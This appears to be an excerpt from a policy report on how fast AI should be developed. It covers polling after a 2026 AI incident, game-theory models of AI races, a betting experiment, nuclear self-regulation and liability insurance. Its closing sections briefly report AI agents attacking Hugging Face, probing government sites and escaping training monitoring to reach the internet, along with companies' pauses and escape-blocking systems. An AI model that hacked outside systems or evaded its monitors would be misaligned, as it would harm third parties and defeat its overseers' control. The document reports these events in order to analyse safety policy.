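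Other surveys do show growing worry, but over longer periods. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) draws on interviews from late June, before the breach became public, and concern had already been rising for years. In September, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported a recent increase, but it followed both Amodei's essay and the Hugging Face incident, so it is hard to know which one people were reacting to.

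One reason for the small change may be that AI already had few supporters. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five recent surveys with different wording and found more negative views than positive ones in all of them. In Pew's survey, 52% were more concerned than excited and only 9% more excited than concerned. Another reason may be that the incident happened among computers, and nobody had to flee their home, as many people did after Three Mile Island.

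The number of deaths does not determine how much attention an accident gets. An experimental reactor in Idaho killed three operators in 1961, and few Americans remember it. Three Mile Island killed nobody immediately, but it took up 40% of television evening news in the first week, and a hit film had just shown audiences what to fear. An AI accident that looked like a familiar film could likewise get a stronger reaction than a more harmful one that nobody could picture.

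More Americans want AI development to slow down than to stop. In a Quinnipiac poll, 47% said American AI companies should slow down, and 30% said they should stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reached the same conclusion from a September poll. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% also supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development, and 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. These answers suggest that tighter rules would be popular after an accident, and that few people would believe a company that said it had fixed the problem.

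A lasting halt would also need support from both parties, because otherwise the next government could lift it. YouGov found that 53% of Democrats consider AI's risks very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. The gap is new. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives had this worry in 2023, compared with 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives in September 2026. An accident might close the gap, or the parties might interpret the accident differently.

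Makarin and colleagues' work on Chernobyl suggests that an accident most helps groups that already want to stop a technology. Several such groups oppose AI. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten Americans wanted the government to protect workers, and about as many wanted it to keep AI under human control. A truck driver who fears for his job and a family living beside a planned data centre could both support restrictions after an accident, even if neither worries much about AI escaping control. Anti-nuclear campaigners in the United States and Germany gained strength from similar alliances, while French campaigners had no major party on their side.

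Still, American utilities stopped ordering reactors in the 1970s even though the public supported nuclear power, and investors have so far kept paying for faster AI despite public doubts.

### How much delay to expect

Whether haste is a mistake depends heavily on whether an accident would cause a lasting halt. In the first break-even example from the case for a careful pace, haste saved one year and raised the chance of an accident by 10 percentage points, so the accident had to cause an average delay of at least 10 years for haste to be a mistake. The table splits that average delay into the three possible responses, using invented probabilities and delays.

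| Response to the accident | Probability | Delay | Contribution to the average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brief pause | 60% | 1 year | 0.6 years |
| Tighter rules that cut the pace by a quarter for 10 years | 30% | 2.5 years | 0.75 years |
| Lasting halt | 10% | 20 years | 2 years |
| Average delay | | | 3.35 years |

With these numbers, the added risk of an accident adds an average delay of about four months, and haste still saves eight. More than half of that delay comes from the least likely response, a lasting halt. Haste would stop saving time if the chance of a lasting halt reached about 46%, assuming a brief pause remained twice as likely as tighter rules.

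Little in the history of other technologies, or in the events of 2026, supports a figure that high for AI. Fear of a backlash is therefore a fairly weak reason for the industry as a whole to slow down. A stronger reason is the direct harm an accident would do, however voters reacted.

An accident that killed thousands could change these odds, especially if investigators traced it to one company's model and no developer could show that its own models didn't have the same fault. A lasting worldwide halt would also require the American and Chinese governments to draw the same lesson. A halt in one country requires much less, as Italy's referendum after Chernobyl showed.

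Hinton expects a much larger accident soon. "Either later this year or next year we'll see Chernobyl," he told The Guardian in November (quoted in Landymore, 2026, *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"*). He means an AI-powered attack on the energy supply that shuts down power grids or the financial system for a long time. He thinks the world could recover and that leaders other than Trump would then take the danger seriously.

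This is a forecast, and Hinton has been wrong about timing before. In 2016 he thought it was obvious that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, and it took longer. But his scenario resembles the one AI executives were privately preparing for, and several companies' models have already broken into outside systems.

A long blackout would be a better test of the nuclear comparison than the Hugging Face incident, because millions of people would feel its effects. The response would depend heavily on what investigators found. If they traced the attack to a model that an American company controlled, Congress would have an obvious target. If criminals had used a model that anyone can download, shutting down American developers would do little to prevent another attack.

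## Can one competitor slow down while others race?

A company that slows down alone usually gives up part of its market and removes only part of the danger. Economists and AI researchers have built several mathematical models of this problem. In most of them, rivals would do better if they all slowed down together. The models differ on how dangerous AI must be before companies slow down voluntarily, and on whether it helps if companies know what their rivals are doing.

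### Why rivals cut safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents one of the simplest models of an AI race, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Chance determines each team's capability, and each team chooses its level of precautions, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its precautions, and the highest score wins. The winner's level of precautions is also the probability that its AI avoids a disaster. If that level is 0.7, there is a 30% chance of a disaster, which would be equally bad for every team.

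Teams also differ in what they want, which the model represents as "enmity". Enmity ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who builds the AI, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team gains by changing its own choice alone. Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. Cutting precautions slightly improves a team's chance of winning, but makes its AI more dangerous in the cases where it would have won anyway. The two effects balance when:

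precautions = range of capability / (enmity × number of teams)

(If this is more than 1, teams take full precautions.) The range is the gap between the weakest and strongest possible teams. With more teams, each has a smaller chance of winning, so it worries less about the danger of its own AI and takes fewer precautions.

The next table applies the model's formulas to a range of 2, meaning capability can vary by twice as much as a team could gain by dropping every precaution.

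| Teams | Enmity | Risk if teams know no one's capability | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if all know everyone's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Information raises the risk because teams can see when the race is close. Suppose every team knows all the teams' capabilities, enmity is 1, and the strongest team leads by 0.3. If the leader set its precautions at 0.5, the runner-up could win by setting its own just below 0.2, and would prefer a 20% chance of success to certain defeat. The leader therefore cuts its precautions to 0.3. The runner-up would then have to take no precautions to win, which guarantees a disaster, so it gives up. The leader wins, with a 70% chance of disaster.

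There are exceptions. If teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot, adding teams can lower the risk, because only weak teams take chances and a weak team rarely beats many others. When enmity and the range are both low, it can also be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

The model's main limitation is that each team chooses only once, so no team can respond when a rival slows down. The model therefore can't show whether restraint by one team would lead to restraint by the others.

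### Why a bigger disaster may not deter anyone

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that companies might not hold back even if the possible disaster were severe. Suppose a company can launch a powerful AI at a cost of 10, with an 80% chance that it works and a 20% chance of a disaster in which each company loses 100. Each company's expected loss from the disaster is then 20. If the company launches first, it can expect 80% of the prize, minus the 20 and the launch cost of 10. If its rival launches first, the company gets no prize but still expects to lose 20.

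Since the company loses 20 either way, that loss doesn't affect whether launching first is better than coming second. Launching first is better whenever the prize is worth more than 12.5, but the company expects to lose money overall unless the prize exceeds 37.5. Making the disaster twice as bad raises the break-even prize from 37.5 to 62.5, while the 12.5 threshold for launching stays the same. A worse disaster therefore widens the range of prizes for which companies launch at an expected loss.

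The pressure is even stronger for a company that thinks it is more careful than its rival. If it believes that its own AI has an 80% chance of working and the rival's only 70%, letting the rival go first adds 10 to its expected loss, so it would launch first for any prize, however small. The paper cites Amodei, Musk and Altman as executives who have justified racing this way. At most one company can be the safest, even if several believe they are.

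Sharing the prize would help. If the loser received 40% of it, companies in this example would no longer launch at an expected loss.

The argument assumes that if one company waits, another will launch anyway with the same chance of disaster, in which case waiting protects nobody. But if a company's restraint could lead its rival to slow down too, the size of the disaster would matter again.

### When companies would pace themselves

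Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study two companies that can watch each other and change speed at any time. Each develops its AI at a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). A safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research can handle, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while both stay at or below the threshold. When the more advanced company goes above it, both face a hazard rate for a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

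A company's profits rise with its own capability at a rate α and fall with its rival's at a smaller rate β. If both companies race, their profits therefore grow at α − β. If both pace themselves to stay exactly at the threshold, their profits grow at g(α − β).

Take g = 0.5, α = 0.3 and β = 0.1, and measure time in years. Racing together makes profits grow at 20% a year and pacing together at 10%, so pacing costs the companies 10 percentage points of growth. If the hazard rate above the threshold is constant, starting from the threshold, joint pacing is worth at least as much as joint racing when:

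hazard rate ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

In this example that means a hazard rate of at least 0.10, or about a 10% chance of disaster each year. The result comes from comparing the total value of future profits under pacing and racing. If r is the rate at which companies discount later profits, the total value per dollar of current yearly profit is 1 / (r − g(α − β)) under pacing and 1 / (r + hazard rate − (α − β)) under racing. At a discount rate of 25%, pacing is worth 6.7 times current yearly profits. Racing is worth 10 times current yearly profits if the hazard rate is 5%, but 5.9 times if it is 12%.

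This comparison applies only if the companies decide together. Suppose instead that one company is slightly ahead, at the safety threshold, and its rival races whatever happens. If the leader slows down to stay at the threshold, it avoids the danger until its rival catches up. But it gives up more growth than it would in a joint slowdown, because the rival's rising capability keeps cutting into the leader's profits. The leader loses (1 − g)α, or 15 percentage points of growth, so slowing down alone is worthwhile only if the hazard rate exceeds 0.15.

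| Hazard rate above the threshold | What the companies can sustain |
| --- | --- |
| Below 10% a year | Racing, but not lasting joint pacing |
| 10% to 15% a year | Either racing or pacing, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above 15% a year | Pacing, while always racing is no longer an equilibrium strategy |

In the middle range, both companies prefer pacing, but each will race if it expects the other to. They can sustain pacing if each paces for as long as the other does and threatens to race forever if the other speeds up.

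Only the leader can reduce the danger by slowing down alone, because the danger depends on the most advanced system. A company that is level with or behind a racing rival loses profits by slowing down and makes nobody safer. In this model, Anthropic's decision to delay its next training run would directly reduce the danger only if Anthropic were ahead. Otherwise, Anthropic would have to persuade a rival to slow down too.

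Faster safety research makes pacing easier because companies give up less growth by staying at the threshold. If the threshold rises at a speed of 0.8 instead of 0.5, the two cutoffs fall to 4% and 6% a year. If it rises at 0.2, they increase to 16% and 24%.

A late start makes pacing harder. If the companies are already above the threshold, the danger continues during a pause until safety research catches up. With a hazard rate of 12% and a discount rate of 25%, two evenly matched companies would both prefer to keep racing if safety research took more than about seven months to catch up.

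These companies care only about profit, and with the numbers above they would race despite a 9% yearly chance of disaster. Fudenberg and Koh point out that executives who also cared about the public would slow down sooner. The numbers are invented, so we can't use the model to judge whether today's danger is above or below any of these cutoffs.

### Seeing what rivals are doing

In the analysis so far, each company sees its rival's capability immediately. In practice, companies develop and use new models internally before outsiders know what they can do. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a fixed lag between building a model and releasing it. During the lag, a company can race in secret and build a lead. Its rival may race too once it finds out, but the company that cheated keeps its lead.

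Using the same example and a 25% discount rate, their formula gives the longest lag at which pacing can survive.

| Hazard rate above the threshold | Longest lag that still allows pacing |
| --- | --- |
| 10% a year | None |
| 10.5% a year | 8 months |
| 11% a year | 17 months |
| 12% a year | 3.2 years |
| 15% a year or more | Any length |

Secrecy is therefore most harmful when the danger is just high enough to make pacing worthwhile. Above that level, companies have enough reason to avoid a disaster that a few months of secrecy would not tempt them to cheat.

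The calculation may understate the problem because it assumes that a model is harmless until release. One of the models that attacked Hugging Face was still unreleased. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators, such as staff from the testing organisation METR, could shorten or remove the lag by reporting on internal models.

The same economists were less optimistic about what such reports would achieve in an earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). *Racing to Ruin* assumes that a company that stops can never restart, and that danger comes only from advancing the technology. If each company immediately sees the other stop, they race only up to a definite point, because a company that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too. If news travels slowly, a company that stops may wait a long time for its rival to respond, and racing until a disaster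 happens can be an equilibrium for both.

Each company may suspect that its rival would never stop. If that suspicion is strong enough, both race until disaster. If it is moderate, faster detection can make matters worse at first, because each company then loses little by waiting for proof that the other has stopped, and neither wants to go first. Stopping first becomes safe again only when detection is faster still.

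This seems to conflict with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that knowing more about rivals usually raises the danger. The results differ because of what the companies learn and whether they can respond to it. A company has reason to hurry if it learns that a rival is close behind, and reason to slow down if it learns that the rival has done so. An embedded evaluator's public report could reveal both, so it would probably do more good if it confirmed whether a company was keeping to an agreed pace without describing everything its newest model could do.

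### How much one company's restraint achieves

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, builds a numerical model of a race between three AI companies. The race starts when AI can automate the engineering work of building AI and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company always uses 5% of its computing power for safety research and divides the rest between serving customers and research on more capable AI. At a given pace, each company's work creates a third of the danger, and a disaster at any of them wipes out all three. A company that finishes the race earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize.

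| Situation | Computing power used for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of disaster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One slows to 0.06% and the others respond | 35% at the other two | About 20 months for the other two | 57% |
| A common rule that may add at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| A common rule with no limit on the delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

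If the rule also required every company to put 25% of its computing power into safety research, the chance of disaster would fall to 4.1%.

When one company almost stops its capability research, the chance of disaster falls by 18 percentage points, which is 27% of the reduction under the common rule. About 14 of those points come from the company's own restraint, and only about 4 from its rivals slowing down in response.

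Gan is more encouraging than Fudenberg and Koh about slowing down alone. This is because every company's system adds to the danger in Gan's model, so any company that slows down removes some of it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, only the most advanced system matters. Gan's model better fits a flaw that could appear in any company's system, while theirs better fits a danger that arises only beyond a certain level of capability. The attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents at other companies suggest that at least some of today's danger comes from several systems at once.

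Gan also quantifies why racing companies refuse to wait. A racing company accepts another month of delay only if that month lowers the total hazard by at least 8.3 percentage points. Of this, 0.25 points reflect the cost of getting its money later. Another 0.5 points arise because the company counts only its own third of the danger it creates, which is an externality. The remaining 7.5 points arise because each month of delay makes the company less likely to win the prize. A rule that delays every company equally leaves their chances of winning unchanged, so a month of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the hazard by 0.25 points.

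If arriving early did not help a company win, the three companies would choose to slow down a lot without any rule, and the chance of disaster would be 12%. More competitors raise the chance of disaster, as Armstrong and colleagues also usually found. It is 53% with two companies and 81% with four or five.

Open publication could slow companies about as much as a common rule would. If every company published its capability findings immediately, each company's research would speed up all of them equally, and none could get ahead. But real companies publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals could use whatever they published. The model also includes only the danger of losing control of AI, not the harm that criminals could do with published methods.

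The figures of 18 months and 75% are assumptions that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, which chose them by judgement. Gan also assumed that racing companies would use half their computing power for capability research, then adjusted the importance of arriving early until this became an equilibrium. The model therefore shows how much arriving early would have to matter for companies to race at that speed, but not that competition makes them do so.

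Other assumptions give different results. If the chance of disaster in a full-speed race is 25%, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%, a reduction of about 21 percentage points instead of 69. If a full-speed race lasts less than about 13 months, no value for the prize makes companies choose the assumed speed. The conclusion that a common rule works better than acting alone is more reliable than any of the percentages.

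The common rule is also close to a pause, with a research share of only 0.06%. Gan assumes, however, that computing power doubles every six months, so after 69 months that share would amount to more than three times the computing power that the racing companies used for capability research at the start. Investors might not keep buying chips at that rate through almost six years of slow progress. A rule that could add at most a year, close to what Amodei wants, would still leave a 47% chance of disaster.

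Gan expects that a voluntary pledge to slow down will fail because each company would gain by breaking it, and concludes that the safety accord signed at the White House in September would not slow the race.

### How people behave in a race

These models assume that competitors calculate correctly and follow their own interests. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race when money is at stake. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and based their main analysis on 338.

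Participants played in pairs, each running an imaginary technology company. In every round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and had a larger immediate payoff. The game ended at a random time after at least five rounds. The player who was ahead won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But the winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with the winner's share of unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% in different versions of the game.

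After the first round, participants chose unsafe development 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time at both 60% and 90%. The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices, but the data supported neither prediction.

Players made unsafe choices at a high rate at 90%, and each had an incentive to do so. In a nine-round game, two players who always played safe would expect about 59 points each, but a player who made a single unsafe choice against a rival who always played safe would win the race and expect about 99. Both players had this incentive, and once both acted on it, neither gained a lead. If both always chose unsafe development, each would expect only about 7 points.

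The clearest pattern was that participants copied their opponents. If the opponent had just chosen unsafe development, the odds that a participant would do the same roughly doubled. This supports the idea that when one company rushes, others become more likely to rush, and perhaps that restraint could spread the same way. The researchers looked for this pattern only after their original predictions had failed, so it still needs to be confirmed in a new experiment.

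Despite the paper's title, the evidence about falling behind is weaker. When both players had just played safe, those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, but this result was statistically significant in only one version of the analysis. After making an unsafe choice themselves, players who were ahead tended to take more risks than those who were behind.

The experiment also left out the shared danger that makes AI races worrying, because each player's unsafe choices risked only that player's own earnings. People might be more careful if their choices could ruin everyone, or less careful because others would bear part of the loss.

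In a follow-up, *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had AI models play the same game and a version with up to five players. The models behaved very differently from one another, and adding competitors had no consistent effect. Some could repeat the rules but made mistakes about the state of the race or the expected payoffs, and rewording the task could change their choices. These results are weak evidence about how company executives would behave, but they are a reason not to use AI models in place of people in studies like this.

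### Races between countries

Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Rendall and colleagues describe two features of that competition that make pacing harder. Governments can count an enemy's planes and missiles but can't measure its AI as accurately, so each may misjudge who is ahead. A government may also fear that a rival with better AI could disable its nuclear weapons or take control of its military networks, so it has more to lose by coming second than a company that loses customers.

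The same fear adds a danger that the company models leave out. A country that expects its rival to gain a decisive lead might start a war to prevent it, without either country's AI ever escaping control. Both governments therefore have a reason to slow down together, even if they don't believe that AI could cause a disaster by itself.

Rendall and colleagues want the United States to improve AI safety on its own as well as through agreements. A country can take some safety measures without falling behind. For example, better security at an American company makes it harder for China to steal the company's models, which protects the American lead.

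### If the industry would recover

*Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models a disaster as permanently ending every company's profits, and describes this as the extinction of the industry. Fudenberg and Koh are thinking mainly of disasters in which people lose control of AI, but an accident that made the public shut the industry down forever would have the same effect on profits. Their models therefore also put the backlash argument for a careful pace in mathematical form.

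An accident doesn't always stop an industry forever. Italy closed its nuclear reactors for good, but Japan has restarted many of its own. The next table shows how much recovery changes the result if an accident shuts both AI companies down for a fixed time and they then continue from where they stopped. It uses the earlier example, again with a 25% discount rate.

| Length of the shutdown | Share of future profits' value lost | Hazard rate at which joint pacing starts to pay |
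| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 22% | 45% a year |
| 5 years | 71% | 14% a year |
| 20 years | 99% | 10% a year |
| Permanent | 100% | 10% a year |

Companies that discount the future this heavily treat a 20-year shutdown almost like a permanent one, but a one-year shutdown barely deters them. Since a brief pause is the most likely response to an AI accident, companies that care only about profit have much less reason to hold back than the original models imply. They have more reason to hold back if they fear an accident that nobody could recover from, or if the law makes them pay for the harm they cause to others.

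A company has more reason to be careful if it expects an accident to ruin it alone, as happened to Cruise, than if its rivals would share the loss. Players in the experiment faced a similar situation, risking only their own money, but still chose unsafe development more than half the time.

American utilities faced much less pressure to race. Many had a monopoly in their area, so they didn't lose customers to a faster neighbour if a reactor took an extra year to build. In Gan's terms, there was little or no prize for arriving first. These utilities could share safety lessons without helping a direct competitor, which is harder for AI companies that sell to the same customers.

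## What companies can do: lessons from reactor operators after 1979

Nine months after the Three Mile Island accident, American utilities set up an organisation to inspect one another's reactors. It still exists, and the plants run much better than they did in 1979, although nobody can say how much of the improvement it caused. AI companies took some similar steps in 2026 by pausing some of their own work and giving outside evaluators access. But the utilities had two advantages that AI companies lack. They seldom competed for customers, and their insurer would cover only members.

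### Why the utilities began policing one another

President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny to investigate the Three Mile Island accident. In October 1979 the commission concluded that the main problems lay with people and organisations rather than equipment. It also described an earlier near-miss whose lessons should have prevented the accident. In September 1977 a relief valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which also had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. The operators misread the water level and cut back the emergency water, just as the Three Mile Island operators did 18 months later. The Ohio reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and its staff found the open valve in time. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox urged the company to send its customers clearer instructions, but none reached Three Mile Island before the accident.

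The commission told the industry to set its own standards of excellence and enforce them. In December 1979 the utilities opened the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). According to the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, they committed to it because they recognized that any one utility's actions affect all the others. A utility in Florida with a perfect record could face expensive new rules because of a mistake in Pennsylvania. Joseph Rees took the title of *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the first detailed history of the change, from the same idea.

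### How INPO puts pressure on bad operators

About every two years, INPO sends a team of roughly 20 people, some of them from other utilities, to spend two weeks at each plant. They watch the staff at work and look for bad habits that haven't yet caused an accident. INPO then gives the plant a private rating from 1 (best) to 5. It also collects reports of near-misses and sends the lessons to every operator, which nobody did after Davis-Besse.

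INPO can't fine a utility or close a plant, so it relies partly on embarrassment. Once a year it gathers the chief executives in a closed session and shows them a ranking from best to worst, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. Those at the bottom have to face colleagues whose businesses would suffer if the worst plant had an accident.

Insurance also gives utilities a reason to stay in INPO. They jointly own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers damage to their plants and requires its members to belong to INPO (Trout, 2024, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*). A utility that left INPO would have to find another insurer for a plant worth billions of dollars.

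INPO's best-known intervention was at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, whose managers it had criticised for years. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators were sleeping on duty. INPO then, unusually, shared its earlier warnings with the utility's board and the NRC, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. Trout cites this as evidence of INPO's power, but it also shows the limits of private criticism, which achieved little until the regulator closed the plant. Trout does list the constant threat of government action among the reasons self-regulation worked, along with peer pressure and the industry's shared dependence on public trust.

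### Did the reactors become safer?

American reactors produced about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and 90.5% in 2009. Rogers (2011) described this increase in *Oil & Gas Operational Reliability & Safety* to oil executives who were considering the nuclear industry as a model. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one per reactor a year in the 2000s.

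The shutdown figures are better evidence on safety than the output figures, since each shutdown means that something went wrong, while high output can also come from postponing checks. In late 2001 the owner of Davis-Besse persuaded the NRC to let the reactor run for several more weeks before an inspection. Workers then found that leaking acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel in the top of the reactor vessel, leaving only a steel lining less than a centimetre thick to hold back the cooling water. This happened even though INPO had been inspecting the plant for two decades.

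No American power reactor has melted down since 1979, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. The country has accumulated about 4,500 reactor-years since then. At Devanney's rate of one major accident per 3,000 reactor-years, the chance of having none in that time would still be about 22%.

INPO's effect is also hard to separate from other changes. The NRC tightened its training requirements and put inspectors at every plant. From the 1990s, competitive electricity markets gave many owners a stronger financial reason to avoid breakdowns. Some plants also stayed badly run. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Safety Culture* (2017) describes two decades of cases in which the regulator had to make owners repair the trust between workers and managers. INPO probably improved safety, because it spread lessons that the industry had ignored, but no study can show how much.

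INPO doesn't publish its ratings or inspection reports, which makes the question harder to answer and prevents a plant's neighbours from finding out how it scored. An anti-nuclear group sued to see the reports INPO had given to the NRC, and in 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could keep them confidential because INPO had supplied them voluntarily. INPO's defenders argue that workers admit mistakes more freely when reporters and lawyers won't read about them. That is a good reason to protect a worker's account of a near-miss, but a weaker reason to hide a plant's overall rating.

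INPO also has to persuade newcomers to join. In the American Nuclear Society's 2026 interview *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*, Place said INPO had set up a committee to hear from new reactor companies but had had little contact with some of them, especially those designing very small reactors. A start-up with no working plants has less to lose from another company's accident than an established utility does.

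### Who pays for a reactor accident

In the 1950s companies were reluctant to build reactors because a single accident could have bankrupted them. Congress responded with the Price–Anderson Act of 1957, which capped their liability and promised government money on top of private insurance. Since the 1970s a pool funded by the reactor owners has replaced the government money as the second layer of coverage. In 2024 Congress extended the act through 2065.

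| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Insurance for the plant | The operator's insurers | $500 million per site |
| Shared pool | The owners of all the reactors, charged only after an accident | Up to about $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion in total |
| Anything above that | Congress decides | No fixed amount |

If an accident caused $10 billion of damage to the public, insurance would pay the first $500 million. Reactor owners would pay the other $9.5 billion, which comes to about $100 million for each of roughly 95 reactors. The law limits the charge to about $25 million per reactor a year, so they would pay it over roughly four years. The charge would be the same for the reactor that caused the accident as for every other reactor.

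A pool like this gives each owner a strong reason to care how the others run their plants, which supports INPO. But it does little to punish the operator at fault. That operator's main financial worry is the loss of its own plant, as the owner of Three Mile Island discovered when it faced a clean-up bill of about $1 billion. (Insurers paid out only about $71 million on claims from the public.)

The total is also small compared with the cost of the worst accidents. The Japanese government estimated the cost of Fukushima at about $120 billion, excluding the dismantling of the plant. That is nearly eight times the American limit of about $15.5 billion. Victims would have to rely on Congress for compensation above that limit. Critics call the act a subsidy because reactor owners don't have to insure against the largest losses. Limits in other countries can be lower still. The minimum amounts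 that *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) lists for the Paris Convention, which covers much of western Europe, add up to €1.5 billion.

### Should AI developers have to carry similar insurance?

Trout proposes a version of the nuclear liability scheme for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause a catastrophic loss or easily could have. Only the model's developer would be liable, even if it had not been careless, and the law would cap the amount. Developers would have to buy insurance to cover this liability.

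The best argument for compulsory insurance is that the leading company may be the one that most underestimates the danger. Suppose the true chance of a $50 billion disaster is 1% a year, but an optimistic company believes it is 0.1%. The company would set aside at most $50 million a year for the risk. An insurer that believed the true figure would charge at least $500 million a year, and the company would have to pay it up front, whatever its executives thought. Insurance also helps when a disaster would cost more than the company owns, since the company couldn't pay for all the damage and so has less reason to fear large losses.

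Insurers might also make developers safer. Nuclear insurers employ engineers who inspect plants, and Trout expects AI insurers to carry out similar inspections, pay for safety research and lobby for stricter rules. The risk is so large that insurers would probably have to pool their money, which would keep them from competing to offer the most lenient terms.

Pricing this insurance would be difficult. Even reactor accidents are too rare for insurers to rely on average past losses, so they work out how a fault could lead to a release of radiation. Nobody can yet trace in the same way how training an AI model could lead to a disaster. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), which also favours using nuclear power as a model, accepts that the sources and likelihood of catastrophic AI risks are less clear than those of nuclear power. An insurer's estimate of the risk could be as wrong as the AI company's,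 although the insurer would at least lose money if its estimate were too low.

*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* warns of disputes over what counts as an "AI incident". The nuclear scheme has had this problem too. The Price–Anderson Act makes it easier to win compensation after an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", but in 1980 the NRC decided that the Three Mile Island accident was not one.

A liability cap is harder to justify for AI. Congress offered one in 1957 to persuade companies to build reactors, but AI companies are already building frontier models without one. Trout replies that nobody would sell unlimited cover at an affordable price, and that a cap far above roughly $200 billion, about 13 times the nuclear limit, would make companies do less business rather than take more care. If a government granted a cap, it could ask for something in return, such as regular inspections by the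 insurers' engineers.

Insurance also can't cover human extinction, since nobody would be left to file a claim. Trout's paper deals only with disasters that insurers could pay for, so it is more useful to people worried about blackouts and cyberattacks than to people who want a ban on superintelligence.

### Pauses and safety cases in 2026

AI companies have no equivalent of INPO, but in 2026 the two leading ones began to pause work when something went wrong. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after its models attacked Hugging Face. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published by OpenAI, gives a second reason for slowing down: early evidence that a forthcoming model might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability defined in the company's safety rules. Anthropic then revealed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks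 after its own incidents (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

Both companies also installed systems that stop work automatically. OpenAI's system pauses the work if staff can't resolve an alert about a model's behaviour within 30 minutes. Anthropic's system blocks anything that looks like an attempt to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person.

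OpenAI has also begun writing safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. Operators of reactors and aircraft have used them for decades. One of OpenAI's safety cases failed. The company had assumed that a model in training could not reach the live internet and that its monitoring would catch any that did. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that an agent reached a public chatbot on 20 September. OpenAI stopped that training run and later paused all training and testing of its most capable models.

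Writing down the assumptions helped OpenAI see which one was false, but had not led anyone to test that assumption thoroughly enough beforehand. A week later the company published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which calls rigorous safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says they are harder to write for AI than for aviation or nuclear power. A reactor engineer can calculate how long the fuel will stay intact without cooling, but a more capable model may do things its developers have never seen.

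OpenAI resumed work on 1 October. According to *Managing frontier AI risk*, which it published in November, frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Shelving a finished model probably costs more than a short pause, because the company has already paid to train it.

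Most of these measures came after something had gone wrong, whereas INPO regularly visits utilities whether or not there has been an accident. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who now runs an AI standards nonprofit, told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

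### How much time Anthropic's delay buys

Anthropic's decision in November was closer to what Adler wants, because no incident prompted it. The company postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, from November to January. Amodei said it would use the time to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees to safety-related work.

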